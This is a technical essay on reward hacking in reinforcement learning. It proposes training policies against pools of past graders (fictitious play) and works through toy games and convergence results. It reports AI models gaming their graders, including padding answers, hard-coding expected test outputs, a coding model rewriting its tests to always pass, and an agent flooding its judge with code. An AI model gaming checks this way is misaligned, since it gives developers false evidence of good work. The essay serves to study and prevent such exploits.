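# Training against pools of past graders: fictitious play as an alternative to slowing the grader

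## How a policy and its grader come to chase each other

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer or takes an action, something scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, and whatever scores it is the *grader*. For a language model, the grader may be a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer), a program that checks a final answer against a key, or another language model acting as judge. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, have the same two parts. The generator, which makes pictures, is the policy, and the discriminator, which is trained to tell those pictures from real ones, is the grader.

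A grader approximates a standard that nobody can compute directly, and it scores some outputs wrongly. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the score an output deserves and r̃ for the score the grader gives it. They define reward hacking as training that shifts the policy towards outputs that raise r̃ while r* falls. A kind of output that does this is called an *exploit*. Examples include answers padded because the grader rewards length and code that hard-codes the results a unit test expects.

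Developers can leave the grader alone while the policy learns, or they can update each in response to the other, which is called *co-training*. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a model that writes solutions together with a model that verifies them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training a model that writes grading criteria, and switches to the criteria model whenever the policy's reward has stayed saturated for a while. Co-training may lead to *cycling*, in which the policy moves from exploit to exploit, the grader is updated to catch each one, and neither improves in any lasting way. *Exploit recurrence* is when an exploit that a past grader caught is rewarded again under a later one.

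### Why graders do not stay fixed

Freezing the grader would prevent a chase, but the grader learned from an earlier model's outputs, and training moves the policy away from them. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot policies, concludes that training pushes the policy towards the region where the grader is wrong, so a correction made once stops holding after the next round. An experiment in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) also suggests that freezing the grader causes problems. A small model learned from a much larger teacher how to guide and reward an agent, using only stored examples. Live training became unstable when this model supplied the reward, whereas a version that learned alongside the policy kept improving.

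The most direct comparison comes from *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 10,000 math problems. In one run, the grader was a fixed reward model that saw the reference answer next to the policy's answer. From about step 120, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of test problems, fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward climbed to nearly 1.0. Another run updated the same reward model at every step. Reward stayed around 0.5, and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

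Co-training gained only half a point over a plain rule-based answer checker, which reached 57.55% with no learned grader. The size of the collapse is also unclear. In the paper's table of final results, the fixed-grader run scores 29.70% on MATH500, far below its level in the training curve. The table also lists that run's average as 38.91%, but its five entries average 29.17%. Both the table and the curve still show a collapse, and a second base model collapsed too.

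How the grader changed matters as much. At each step, Hong and colleagues took an answer from the policy that the rule-based checker accepted, had an assistant model turn it into a wrong one, and trained the grader to score the original above the wrong version. The grader never trained directly on the policy's exploits. Its accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed around 89.7%, moving by less than half a percentage point, so whatever protected the policy did not improve the grader's benchmark score.

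Some frozen graders remain reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy trained for 100 steps against a frozen judge whose stated probabilities had first been calibrated on answers from other models. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. That run was short, though, since the collapse in the mathematics experiment began after step 100, and with larger batches. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies of noisy graders, describes a case in which reward and correctness diverged from about step 250 even with a deterministic logic checker. It also suggests that some graders remain reliable because a systematic error does harm only if the policy can reach the outputs that trigger it. The experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) support this. They trained the same starting policy against several deliberately degraded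 checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. The errors the policy exploited were generous scores for behaviour it could already produce.

The case for updating a grader is strong when training runs long and the policy can find the grader's errors. But an update fixes only the errors that somebody has noticed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques, at first rewarding it for covering the points that human critics had made, and the model learned to write too many critiques. The paper changed the measure to penalise excess, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques, so the paper added an instruction to check for repetition. An audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) suggests that there may be many such errors to fix. Three frontier models, explicitly asked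 to cheat, found exploits in 409 of 1,860 agent tasks, often several different ones in the same task.

Sometimes one fix to the grader is enough. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to overwhelm its judge by filling its messages with increasingly complex code, and adding a style check stopped it. By contrast, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated regulatory settings where loopholes kept accumulating through 100 rounds of patching. Many of those patches addressed an exploit's wording but not its mechanism, so later outputs looked more compliant but worked the same way.

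### Three exploits and one guard

None of these cases shows a full cycle, since no old exploit demonstrably came back. A small game with made-up numbers illustrates how a full cycle can arise.

Suppose a policy has three exploits available, A, B and C, and its grader can guard against only one at a time. An unguarded exploit scores 1 and a guarded one scores 0. An honest answer always scores 0.8, rather than 1, because graders undervalue some good work. The policy tries to maximise its score and the grader tries to minimise it.

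| Policy's choice | Grader guards A | Grader guards B | Grader guards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose a grader always guards against the exploit the policy used last. When the policy uses A, the grader guards against A. B now scores 1 and honesty scores only 0.8, so the policy switches to B. The grader then guards against B, but C scores 1 and A scores 1 again. Honesty is never the policy's best choice, so the policy keeps exploiting forever, even though the grader responds correctly to each move.

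A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. Both players above always play a best response to the other's latest move, so their strategies cycle.

The grader can instead use a *mixed strategy*, choosing at random, with fixed probabilities, which exploit to guard against. If it guards against A with probability p, exploit A scores 1 − p on average, which is below honesty's score of 0.8 when p exceeds 0.2. The same holds for B and C. Keeping all three below 0.8 takes a total probability of just over 0.6, and the grader has a total of 1 to divide among them. If it guards against each a third of the time, every exploit averages 2/3 and honesty scores highest. A developer could get the same effect by keeping three graders, one for each guard, and averaging their scores.

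The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever the policy gains, the grader loses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. An honest policy and the one-third mixture form a Nash equilibrium. The policy's payoff would drop from 0.8 to 2/3 if it switched to an exploit, and the grader cannot reduce the payoff of an honest answer below 0.8 with any choice of guard.

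The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than at equilibrium. A grader that always guards A lets the policy collect 1 instead of the equilibrium 0.8, so its exploitability is 0.2. A policy that always uses A can be held to 0, so its exploitability is 0.8. If the policy spreads itself evenly over the three exploits, the grader can at best hold it to 2/3, and its exploitability falls to about 0.13. Among policies, only the honest one has an exploitability of zero.

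Two other features of the game also matter outside it. First, the mixture works because there are few exploits. If the grader guards n exploits equally often, each scores 1 − 1/n on average, so honesty, which scores 0.8, only ties with five exploits and loses with six. Second, the grader can easily drift out of the equilibrium. Once the policy answers honestly, every guard yields the same 0.8, so the policy's current output gives the grader no reason to keep mixing. If the grader drifts towards guarding A alone, B and C will again score higher than honesty.

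The game is a simplification. Real graders are mostly trained to be accurate rather than to hold scores down, as in the mathematics experiment. A grader that minimised scores would also mark down honest answers if it could, and the illustration prevents this by fixing the score for honesty at 0.8.

### Forgetting, and lack of room

The grader in the illustration can guard against only one exploit at a time. Another grader might have ample capacity and still cycle, because each update trains it on the latest exploit and overwrites what it had learned about earlier ones. The two cases look the same from the policy's side, but they need different fixes. Retraining a grader on its old failures helps if it has forgotten them, but does little if it lacks the capacity to guard against them all at once.

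Research on evolving game players partly separates cycling caused by limited capacity from cycling caused by selection against current opponents only. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, bred two populations of rock–paper–scissors players against each other for 256 generations. The ideal strategy in that game is to choose each move a third of the time. In their first study, each player carried three numbers, its probabilities for the three moves, so any player could have represented the ideal mixture. The populations cycled anyway. One came to favour paper, the other turned to scissors, the first answered with rock, and a full cycle took roughly 40 generations. Players survived by beating their present opponents and gained nothing from being able to beat the opponents of 20 generations earlier.

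In the second study, the players were small deterministic machines that responded to their opponents' moves by fixed rules. None of them could play the ideal mixture, and the populations cycled again, this time irregularly. The study does not isolate the effect of this limitation, because selection was again based only on play against current opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock attribute the irregularity to the mutations, most of which changed nothing while a few changed a great deal.

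A simple way to tell whether a learned grader forgot old exploits or lacked the capacity to catch them all is to train a fresh copy on every known exploit at once. If the copy catches them all, the original had forgotten some, but if the copy still misses some, the grader lacked capacity. There is some reason to expect limited capacity in some cases. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a common experimental design in which a *gold reward model*, much larger than the grader under study, stands in for human judgement. The size difference is deliberate and mimics the assumption that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

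### Reading the chase from saved checkpoints

An ordinary training log cannot show a cycle, because it records each policy's score only against the current grader. In the illustration below, that score is 1 in every round. Saving copies of both models during training and then running every policy against every grader helps reveal the cycle. Each policy in the illustration is a best response to the previous round's grader, and each new grader then guards against the exploit that policy used.

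| | Grader 1 (guards A) | Grader 2 (guards B) | Grader 3 (guards C) | Grader 4 (guards A) | Grader 5 (guards B) | Grader 6 (guards C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 (uses A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy 2 (uses B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy 3 (uses C) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 4 (uses A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy 5 (uses B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy 6 (uses C) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

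Exploit recurrence shows up along a row. Grader 1 catches policy 1, but the same policy scores 1 again under grader 2. Cycling appears across the whole table as diagonal bands of zeros. If later graders still caught earlier exploits, every entry on the diagonal and to its right would be 0.

Steady overoptimisation of one grader follows a different pattern. With only one grader, the table has a single column. The score rises from one policy to the next, while true quality improves for a time and then declines. The fixed-grader run in Hong and colleagues follows this pattern, and nothing in it recurs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the grader between rounds can reduce this kind of overoptimisation, though the gains levelled off after three rounds.

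The nearest precedent for a complete table comes from image generation. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from one training run on photographs of house numbers and played all 400 pairings to measure progress. Later generators fooled more of the discriminators, in line with an independent quality score. When the researchers left out pairs from distant points in training to save effort, the plain average win rate stopped being informative, because some of the most useful matches were between early generators and late discriminators. An old exploit would reappear in matches of this kind, so a developer looking for recurrence needs to include them.

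Real tables are seldom as regular as the one above. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 published plots of this kind from evolutionary experiments. None had regular diagonal bands, and 10 had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. Their second study produced this patchwork from genuine cycling, and a third produced it from random drift, with selection switched off. They suggest also tracking concrete behaviour, for instance by marking each generation in which a population mostly plays paper. The equivalent for a language model is to label which exploit each checkpoint uses and to measure quality independently, since a late policy may score 1 under an early grader because its answers are good.

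Labels alone can also suggest a cycle where there is none. The coding model in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) had write access to its own tests. It first rewrote them, but its solutions failed even the rewritten versions. It went back to attempting honest solutions, then returned to rewriting, now with tests that only printed a message and always passed. On a chart of behaviour this resembles one turn of a cycle, but the model had found a better exploit of the same kind. The grader had not changed, and the early rewrites would still have failed.

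Oscillating scores are weak evidence too. In *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018), the generator and discriminator losses oscillated during training, while the duality gap settled, indicating that the pair had converged. The duality gap adds up how much a best-responding opponent could beat each side by, so in a zero-sum game it is the sum of the two exploitabilities. In the illustration, the gap is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 when policy and grader are both stuck on A.

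Even a full table covers only the opponents that one run produced, so a grader that catches every exploit in its own history may still miss one that its policy never found. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) studies simulated predator and prey robots, which tend to discover, forget and rediscover the same strategies. It distinguishes progress against recent opponents, against all earlier ones, and against every possible opponent. Estimating the last requires opponents from separate runs.

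Developers have three main options for breaking this cycle. The first is to slow the grader, so that it changes little with each policy update and does not adapt entirely to the latest exploit. The second is to keep frozen copies of past graders and score the current policy with all of them. This approach derives from fictitious play in game theory, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past strategies. The third is to keep a single grader and train it on stored outputs from past policies as well. This addresses forgetting directly, but a grader that only has the capacity to guard against one exploit at a time will still have that limit.

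## Fictitious play: answering the average of past opponents

George Brown proposed fictitious play in a 1949 RAND Corporation report, and published it in 1951, as a way to compute the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Each treats all of the other's past moves, weighted equally, as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it.

Write u(p, g) for the score that policy p gets from grader g. The first policy is arbitrary. After t rounds there are t past policies and t past graders, and the next round goes like this:

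pₜ₊₁ = the policy p that maximises [u(p, g₁) + … + u(p, gₜ)] / t

gₜ₊₁ = the grader g that minimises [u(p₁, g) + … + u(pₜ₊₁, g)] / (t + 1)

The policy moves first here, and the grader then answers a record that includes the new policy. This order suits co-training, where developers correct a grader after seeing what the policy did. Most theorists now study a simultaneous version, in which the grader's sum also stops at round t. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's own process differed from the modern one in the order of moves.

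The two lines contain two different averages, and it is easy to implement only one. The policy answers the average of past graders, so the developer keeps a frozen copy of every grader, a *grader pool*, and rewards the policy with the mean of their scores, which makes it a *mean-score pool*. Scoring each answer with one randomly chosen grader from the pool gives the same reward on average and takes less compute. The grader answers the average of past policies, so its training data has to come from all past policies in equal parts, not just the latest one.

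### Ten rounds with three exploits

In the three-exploit game, the grader can guard only one exploit at a time, and an honest answer scores 0.8. Against a pool of past graders, an exploit scores 1 minus the share of them that guard it, so it beats an honest answer only while that share is below 20%. The grader's best response to the record of past policies is to guard the exploit the policy has used most often.

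The example needs rules for breaking ties. The policy starts with A. It answers honestly when honesty and an exploit score the same, and it chooses between equally good exploits alphabetically. When two exploits have been equally common, the grader guards against the more recent one.

| Round | Past graders guarding A / B / C | Policy's choice | Uses of A / B / C so far | New grader guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
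| 1 | none yet | A | 1 / 0 / 0 | A |
| 2 | 100% / 0% / 0% | B | 1 / 1 / 0 | B |
| 3 | 50% / 50% / 0% | C | 1 / 1 / 1 | C |
| 4 | 33% / 33% / 33% | Honest | 1 / 1 / 1 | C |
| 5 | 25% / 25% / 50% | Honest | 1 / 1 / 1 | C |
| 6 | 20% / 20% / 60% | Honest | 1 / 1 / 1 | C |
| 7 | 17% / 17% / 67% | A | 2 / 1 / 1 | A |
| 8 | 29% / 14% / 57% | B | 2 / 2 / 1 | B |
| 9 | 25% / 25% / 50% | Honest | 2 / 2 / 1 | B |
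| 10 | 22% / 33% / 44% | Honest | 2 / 2 / 1 | B |

The first three rounds look like the endless chase. In round 4 the pool holds one grader of each kind, every exploit averages 2/3, and the policy answers honestly for the first time. But honest answers don't change which exploit the grader guards against. It keeps guarding against C, so the shares of the pool that guard against A and B shrink. In round 7 exploit A, which the first grader had caught, outscores honest answers again, so a pool of all past graders did not prevent exploit recurrence.

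Exploitation does become rare. If we continue the same calculation, the policy exploits in 5 of the first 10 rounds, 11 of the first 100 and 16 of the first 1,000. The duality gap was 1 when the policy and grader were both stuck on A. For their averages, it is 0.1 after 10 rounds, 0.018 after 100 and about 0.003 after 1,000.

If the policy answers only the latest grader instead of the average of past graders, it never becomes honest, however many past policies the grader answers, because a single guard always leaves two exploits scoring 1. If instead only the grader drops its average and answers the latest policy, the first 21 rounds are the same as with both averages. That is a coincidence of this game, and the convergence theorem for fictitious play requires both averages.

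### What convergence means

Robinson (1951) proved that theorem in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. In any zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the gap between what the two players' average strategies guarantee shrinks to zero, regardless of how ties are broken and whether the players move simultaneously or in turn. Taking turns appeared to converge faster in her numerical examples.

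Her proof works by induction on the size of the payoff table. It divides a long run into stretches of equal length. If some strategy is never a best response during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, so the accumulated gap can grow only a little. If every strategy is a best response at some point in a stretch, their accumulated scores cannot differ by much, and the gap at the end of the stretch is at most a fixed multiple of the stretch's length. In both cases, the gap divided by the number of rounds goes to zero as the run gets longer.

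In the three-exploit game, honesty is the only equilibrium policy, because it guarantees 0.8 and any policy that sometimes exploits scores less than that against the even mixture of guards. The theorem implies that the policy's average must approach equilibrium, so the share of rounds in which it exploits must tend to zero.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs, however, and convergence doesn't imply honesty. With six exploits and one guard, where exploits outscore honesty even against an evenly mixed pool, the equilibrium policy plays the six exploits with equal probability, and fictitious play converges to that policy. Training against a pool can stop the cycling, but it doesn't change the equilibrium.

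The grader's average behaves differently from the policy's because any mixture that gives each guard at least 20% is an equilibrium, so the grader's equilibria fill a whole region. In the example, the pool is 47% guarding A, 20% B and 33% C after 100 rounds, and 23%, 20% and 57% after 1,000. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves, for the simultaneous version, that when one player's equilibria fill a region and all of them give every option some weight, that player's average never settles on a single equilibrium, provided it starts outside the region. Part of the reason is what Moon calls inertia: inside the region, the player keeps doing what it was doing until it leaves. For example, the grader goes on guarding C after the policy has turned honest. In this game, then, old exploits never stop returning, but their returns take up an ever smaller fraction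 of the run.

Real policies and graders have continuous parameters rather than a short list of moves. *Fictitious play for continuous games* (Danskin, 1954) extended Robinson's result to games with continuous payoffs over compact (closed and bounded) strategy sets. *Fictitious play for continuous games revisited* (Danskin, 1981) then allowed some inaccuracy in each round's maximisation and minimisation. This is closer to training a network, but a best response must still be the best strategy overall, or close to it, while gradient training finds a strategy that is good compared with nearby ones.

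A single grader with averaged weights is also not a valid substitute for a mixture of graders. *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games* proves convergence for averages of strategies, but only where the payoff is concave in one player's strategy and convex in the other's. A neural network's score is generally neither concave nor convex in its weights.

### How fast the gap closes

Robinson's theorem gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes. In 1958 Shapiro derived a rate from her proof. If one player has m strategies and the other n, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant that depends on the game. For the three-exploit game, with four strategies against three, that is t^(−1/5). A year later Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game.

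*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the conjecture using a very simple game. Each player picks one of n options, and the first player scores 1 if the picks match. Daskalakis and Pan found a course of play whose gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n), but it needs an adversary to break each tie in whatever way keeps the gap wide. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that the same game obeys Karlin's rate under a fixed tie-breaking rule. Slow convergence could therefore still have been an artefact of adversarial tie-breaking.

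Fictitious play can converge slowly even when ties are almost absent. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten options per player in which no ties occur after the first move and the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). The game couples three copies of rock–paper–scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time, then moves to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel earlier progress, so each return to a copy is like starting it afresh. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this result. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), also without ties after the first move. Twenty options are enough for t^(−1/4), and 76 for t^(−1/8). So no single negative power of t bounds the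 gap in all games.

| If the gap shrinks as | Rounds needed to halve it | Rounds needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2), Karlin's rate | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| t^(−1/3), Wang's game | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| t^(−1/5), Shapiro's bound for the three-exploit game | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

These are worst cases, from games that mathematicians designed to converge slowly. When Daskalakis and Pan ran fictitious play on games with random payoffs, the gap seemed to close at about Karlin's rate, and it closes faster than that in the three-exploit game. In a continuous-time version, where the players adjust smoothly, the gap closes at a rate of 1/t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reviews several variants of the step-by-step procedure, including one in which each player also answers the move the opponent would make next.

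Still, these results offer very little to a training run that can use only tens of graders. Going from 10 graders to 40 halves the gap at Karlin's rate and removes about a quarter of it at t^(−1/5). The constants are unknown, and the long-run rate may not apply by round 40. We therefore can't conclude from the theory that a pool of 30 graders is adequate. That has to be measured, for example by training a fresh policy against the pool and seeing what it finds.

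Equal weighting has another drawback in a short run, which matters because real policies discover exploits late. Suppose the policy finds a new exploit after 30 rounds, and none of the 30 graders in the pool guards against it. If honesty scores 0.8, the exploit scores higher than honesty until a fifth of the pool catches it, which takes at least eight more graders. If the policy found the exploit after 100 rounds, it would take 25. Equal weighting keeps protections against old exploits in force, but it also slows the response to new ones because each added grader counts for less as the pool grows.

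### The average and the latest policy

All of these results concern averages. For rock–paper–scissors, Wang gives the full sequence of moves in fictitious play under a simple tie-breaking rule: rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven, paper nine, scissors eleven and so on. Both players make the same move in every round. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 and scissors 320. A best-responding opponent would win only about 0.02 points per round against that average, but a full point per round against the latest player, who is about to play rock 61 times in a row. The runs keep getting longer, but they grow more slowly than the total number of rounds, so the average converges while the players keep cycling.

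*Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls this weak convergence. One response is stochastic fictitious play, where players deliberately randomise. Theorists have shown that the players' actual behaviour then converges too in several classes of games.

To use the average itself, a developer can keep every checkpoint of the policy and pick one at random for each answer. The same checkpoint has to write the whole answer, because blending the checkpoints' probabilities equally at every word would give weight to checkpoints that would hardly ever have written the text so far, and could produce answers that none of them would give. Alternatively, the developer can distil the checkpoints by sampling complete answers from all of them in equal numbers and training one new model to imitate those answers.

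Either way, the deployed model reproduces the behavior of earlier policies. After ten rounds of the three-exploit game, the average policy exploits half the time, although the latest policy is honest. Dropping a fixed number of early checkpoints reduces the exploitation without changing the average's long-run limit. With the first 12 left out, the average over the first 100 rounds exploits in 5 of 88 cases instead of 11 of 100. But where honesty is the equilibrium, one honest checkpoint is as good as any mixture, and a developer would do better to select it by scoring candidates against the whole pool. Mixing policies is worthwhile only when the equilibrium itself is mixed, as in rock–paper–scissors.

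For graders, by contrast, the result of fictitious play is the whole pool. The latest grader in the example always guards exactly one exploit, so a developer who kept only that grader and trained a new policy against it would restart the chase at once.

### Learned best responses

Brown's procedure assumes that each player can look up the best response in a table. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, used machine learning instead and tested the method on poker. Each player learns an approximate best response by reinforcement learning, from stored games against the opponent's average strategy. It also learns a model of its own average strategy by supervised learning, from a record of its past play.

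The theory allows imperfect best responses, provided their shortfall goes to zero over time. Starting each best response from the previous one makes that more plausible. In round k + 1 the opponent's average moves by a step of about 1/(k + 1), so the previous best response is still nearly right. Heinrich and colleagues prove that its shortfall grows by at most that fraction of the payoff range, which is 5% at round 20. They leave open whether a fixed amount of training per round guarantees convergence. In co-training, a vanishing shortfall is the assumption most likely to fail, because a policy that has not yet found an exploit is not best-responding, and the shortfall may be large without anyone noticing.

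Their experiments give some reason for optimism. In a game equivalent to the last betting round of Limit Texas Hold'em, with realistic beliefs about the opponent's cards, the learned version reduced exploitability to 0.11 in 30 seconds. An exact version that examined every state of the game was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. In a tiny six-card poker game, the exact version did clearly better. Learning helps when the game is too large to examine in full, as any language task is.

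Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, implemented fictitious play with two neural networks, one for the best response and one for the average strategy. In Leduc poker, a small game, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06, while standard deep reinforcement learning diverged. In full Limit Texas Hold'em, it played nearly as well as the strongest programs of the time, which relied on considerable expert knowledge.

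The most useful result for grader pools comes from changing the memory behind the average. The standard version used reservoir sampling, which holds a fixed number of examples and replaces them at random so that every past moment is equally likely to be in the store. Training diverged with a sliding window that kept only recent behaviour, and performance was noisy with a memory weighted exponentially towards the recent past. This is one comparison in one small card game, and the memory held a player's own behaviour rather than a set of graders. Still, it suggests that the equal weight on old play matters and that a store of fixed size can provide it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, later used a form of fictitious self-play, and Fictitious GAN applied the averaging idea to image generators.

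### When the grader is not an opponent

Unlike poker, grading is not zero-sum. A reward model is trained to predict human labels. When it overrates an exploit, its predictions become less accurate and the policy benefits. But underrating a good answer hurts both the reward model and the policy, so both would benefit from a correction.

Sometimes the difference is harmless. Suppose the grader in the three-exploit game is penalised for inaccuracy: 1 for passing an exploit, 0 for catching one, and 0.2 for undervaluing an honest answer that deserved full marks. The game is no longer zero-sum, but every row of the ten-round table stays the same because the 0.2 penalty is the same whichever exploit the grader guards. More generally, an added loss that depends only on what the policy does doesn't change the grader's best response, so Robinson's theorem also holds for any game that differs from a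 zero-sum one only in this way.

A problem arises when a guard makes the grader less accurate on good answers. For example, a grader that penalizes length to discourage padding also penalizes honest answers that need to be long. As the policy improves, honest answers come to dominate the record, and training the grader for accuracy on that record increasingly favors dropping the length penalty, which would let padding raise scores again. Training a purely adversarial grader would not create this pressure.

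Fictitious play can fail to converge in games of this mixed kind. Daskalakis and Pan recall that Lloyd Shapley constructed an example with two players and three strategies each. The strategies can be arranged in a circle. One player scores 1 for matching the other's choice, the other scores 1 for being one step behind, and all other outcomes score 0. Under fictitious play the players move round the circle, much as in rock–paper–scissors, but each run of identical moves is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest run therefore always makes up nearly a third of the record, so the averages keep cycling and never reach the equilibrium, in which both players choose evenly among the three strategies.

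Shapley's game shows that fictitious play can fail to converge, but not that it will fail between a language model and its reward model. The games that Moon lists as guaranteed to converge include zero-sum games, games in which both players have identical interests, and nearly all games in which one player has only two strategies. A policy and a grader trained on human labels have partly opposed and partly shared interests, so the guarantees for zero-sum and identical-interest games are suggestive here. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* adds that outside zero-sum games, play cannot in general converge cyclically to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two strategies.

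In any finite game, if the averages do settle, they settle on a Nash equilibrium, because once an average has stopped moving, anything the other player keeps choosing must be a best response to it. A reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, credits this result to Fudenberg and Levine. A developer could in principle watch whether the pool's verdicts and the mix of behaviours level off, although in Shapley's game the swings become so slow that a short run might look settled when it is not.

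The other result that holds without the zero-sum assumption is a limit on how much an exploit can score. If a fraction f of the graders in a mean-score pool catch an exploit completely, it can score at most 1 − f, regardless of how those graders were produced. If honesty scores 0.8, an exploit that a fifth of the current pool catches completely can't outscore honesty. Without the zero-sum assumption, however, a developer has no assurance that future graders will keep that fraction high enough as the pool grows.

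## What slowing the grader does, and how it differs from averaging

A mean-score pool changes gradually, because each new grader joins many old ones. A developer can also get gradual change from a *slow grader*, a single grader that changes only a little with each policy update. There are three common ways to build one.

With a small learning rate, the grader trains continuously but takes short steps. With rare updates, it stays frozen for many policy updates and then trains all at once. With a moving average, the developer keeps two copies of the grader. The training copy learns at full speed. The scoring copy, which rewards the policy, shifts its weights a fixed fraction of the way towards the training copy's weights at every step. This fraction is called the *rate*, and at a rate of 0.01 the scoring copy lags roughly 100 steps behind.

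If the grader updates rarely, the policy has a fixed target for long stretches and enough time to exploit it fully. In the three-exploit game, updating the grader every 50 rounds produces the same chase at a fiftieth of the speed, with 50 rounds of A, then 50 of B, then 50 of C. The policy has no fixed target under a small learning rate or a moving average, but the moving average delays corrections that the grader's training copy has already learned.

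### A chase between two numbers

The effect of speed is easy to calculate in a game where each player controls one number. Let x be how much longer the policy's answers are than they should be, with negative values for answers that are too short. Let y be the credit the grader gives for each unit of extra length. The policy is trained to maximise xy and the grader to minimise it, and at equilibrium both numbers are zero. If y starts above zero, the policy lengthens its answers, and the grader lowers y until it penalises length. The policy then shortens its answers until they are too short, and the grader raises y until it rewards length again.

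Suppose both players update at the same moment, each in the direction that helps it. The policy's step size is d and the grader's is e·d, so e = 1 means they learn equally fast and e = 0.01 means the grader learns 100 times more slowly:

new x = x + d·y

new y = y − e·d·x

If we square both lines and add them, giving x² a weight of e, the cross terms cancel:

e·(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + e·d²) · (e·x² + y²)

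The square root of e·x² + y² measures how far the pair is from equilibrium. It grows by a factor of √(1 + e·d²) at every step, so the pair spirals outwards however slow the grader is. One cycle takes about 2π/(d√e) steps. Because of the square root, making the grader 100 times slower makes the cycle only ten times longer. With d = 0.1, the numbers are:

| | Equal speeds (e = 1) | Grader 100 times slower (e = 0.01) |
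|---|---|---|
| Steps per cycle | 63 | 628 |
| Growth of the spiral per cycle | 37% | 3% |
| Size of the policy's swings relative to the grader's | 1 | 10 |

The slow grader reduces the growth per cycle, but it also lets the policy move in one direction for ten times as long before turning it round, so the policy's errors become much larger. A developer could also easily mistake the slower cycle for steady overoptimisation, because a run of 300 steps would cover less than half of it and the answers would be too long throughout.

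The pair spirals outward only when the policy and grader update simultaneously. If the steps are small and the grader responds to the policy's new x instead of its old one, the pair circles indefinitely without moving further out.

A moving average makes this chase worse. Suppose the training copy learns as fast as the policy, and the scoring copy follows the training copy at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. With very small steps and no moving average, the policy and grader would circle at a constant distance from equilibrium. With the moving average, the solutions of s³ + 0.1s² + 0.1 = 0 describe the motion. Two of them are 0.2 ± 0.4i, where 0.2 is the rate of growth and 0.4 is the speed of turning. Each cycle therefore takes 2.5 times as long as it would without the average, and ends about 23 times further from equilibrium than it began. The swings grow because the scoring copy lags. It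 starts to penalise length only when the answers are already far too long, and continues after they have become too short.

### Restraining the policy

Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its starting version. The usual cost is a KL penalty, which measures how much the two versions' output probabilities differ. Close to the starting version, it grows roughly with the square of the distance. A cost of (t/2)x² can stand in for it here, where t is the strength of the penalty. With very small steps, the game becomes:

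rate of change of x = y − t·x

rate of change of y = −e·x

The motion now depends on the solutions of s² + t·s + e = 0, which are s = (−t ± √(t² − 4e))/2. Their real parts are negative for any positive t, so the swings die out. When e is at most t²/4, the square root is real, and the policy and grader return to equilibrium without oscillating. With t = 0.2, e must be at most 0.01, so the grader must be at least 100 times slower than the policy.

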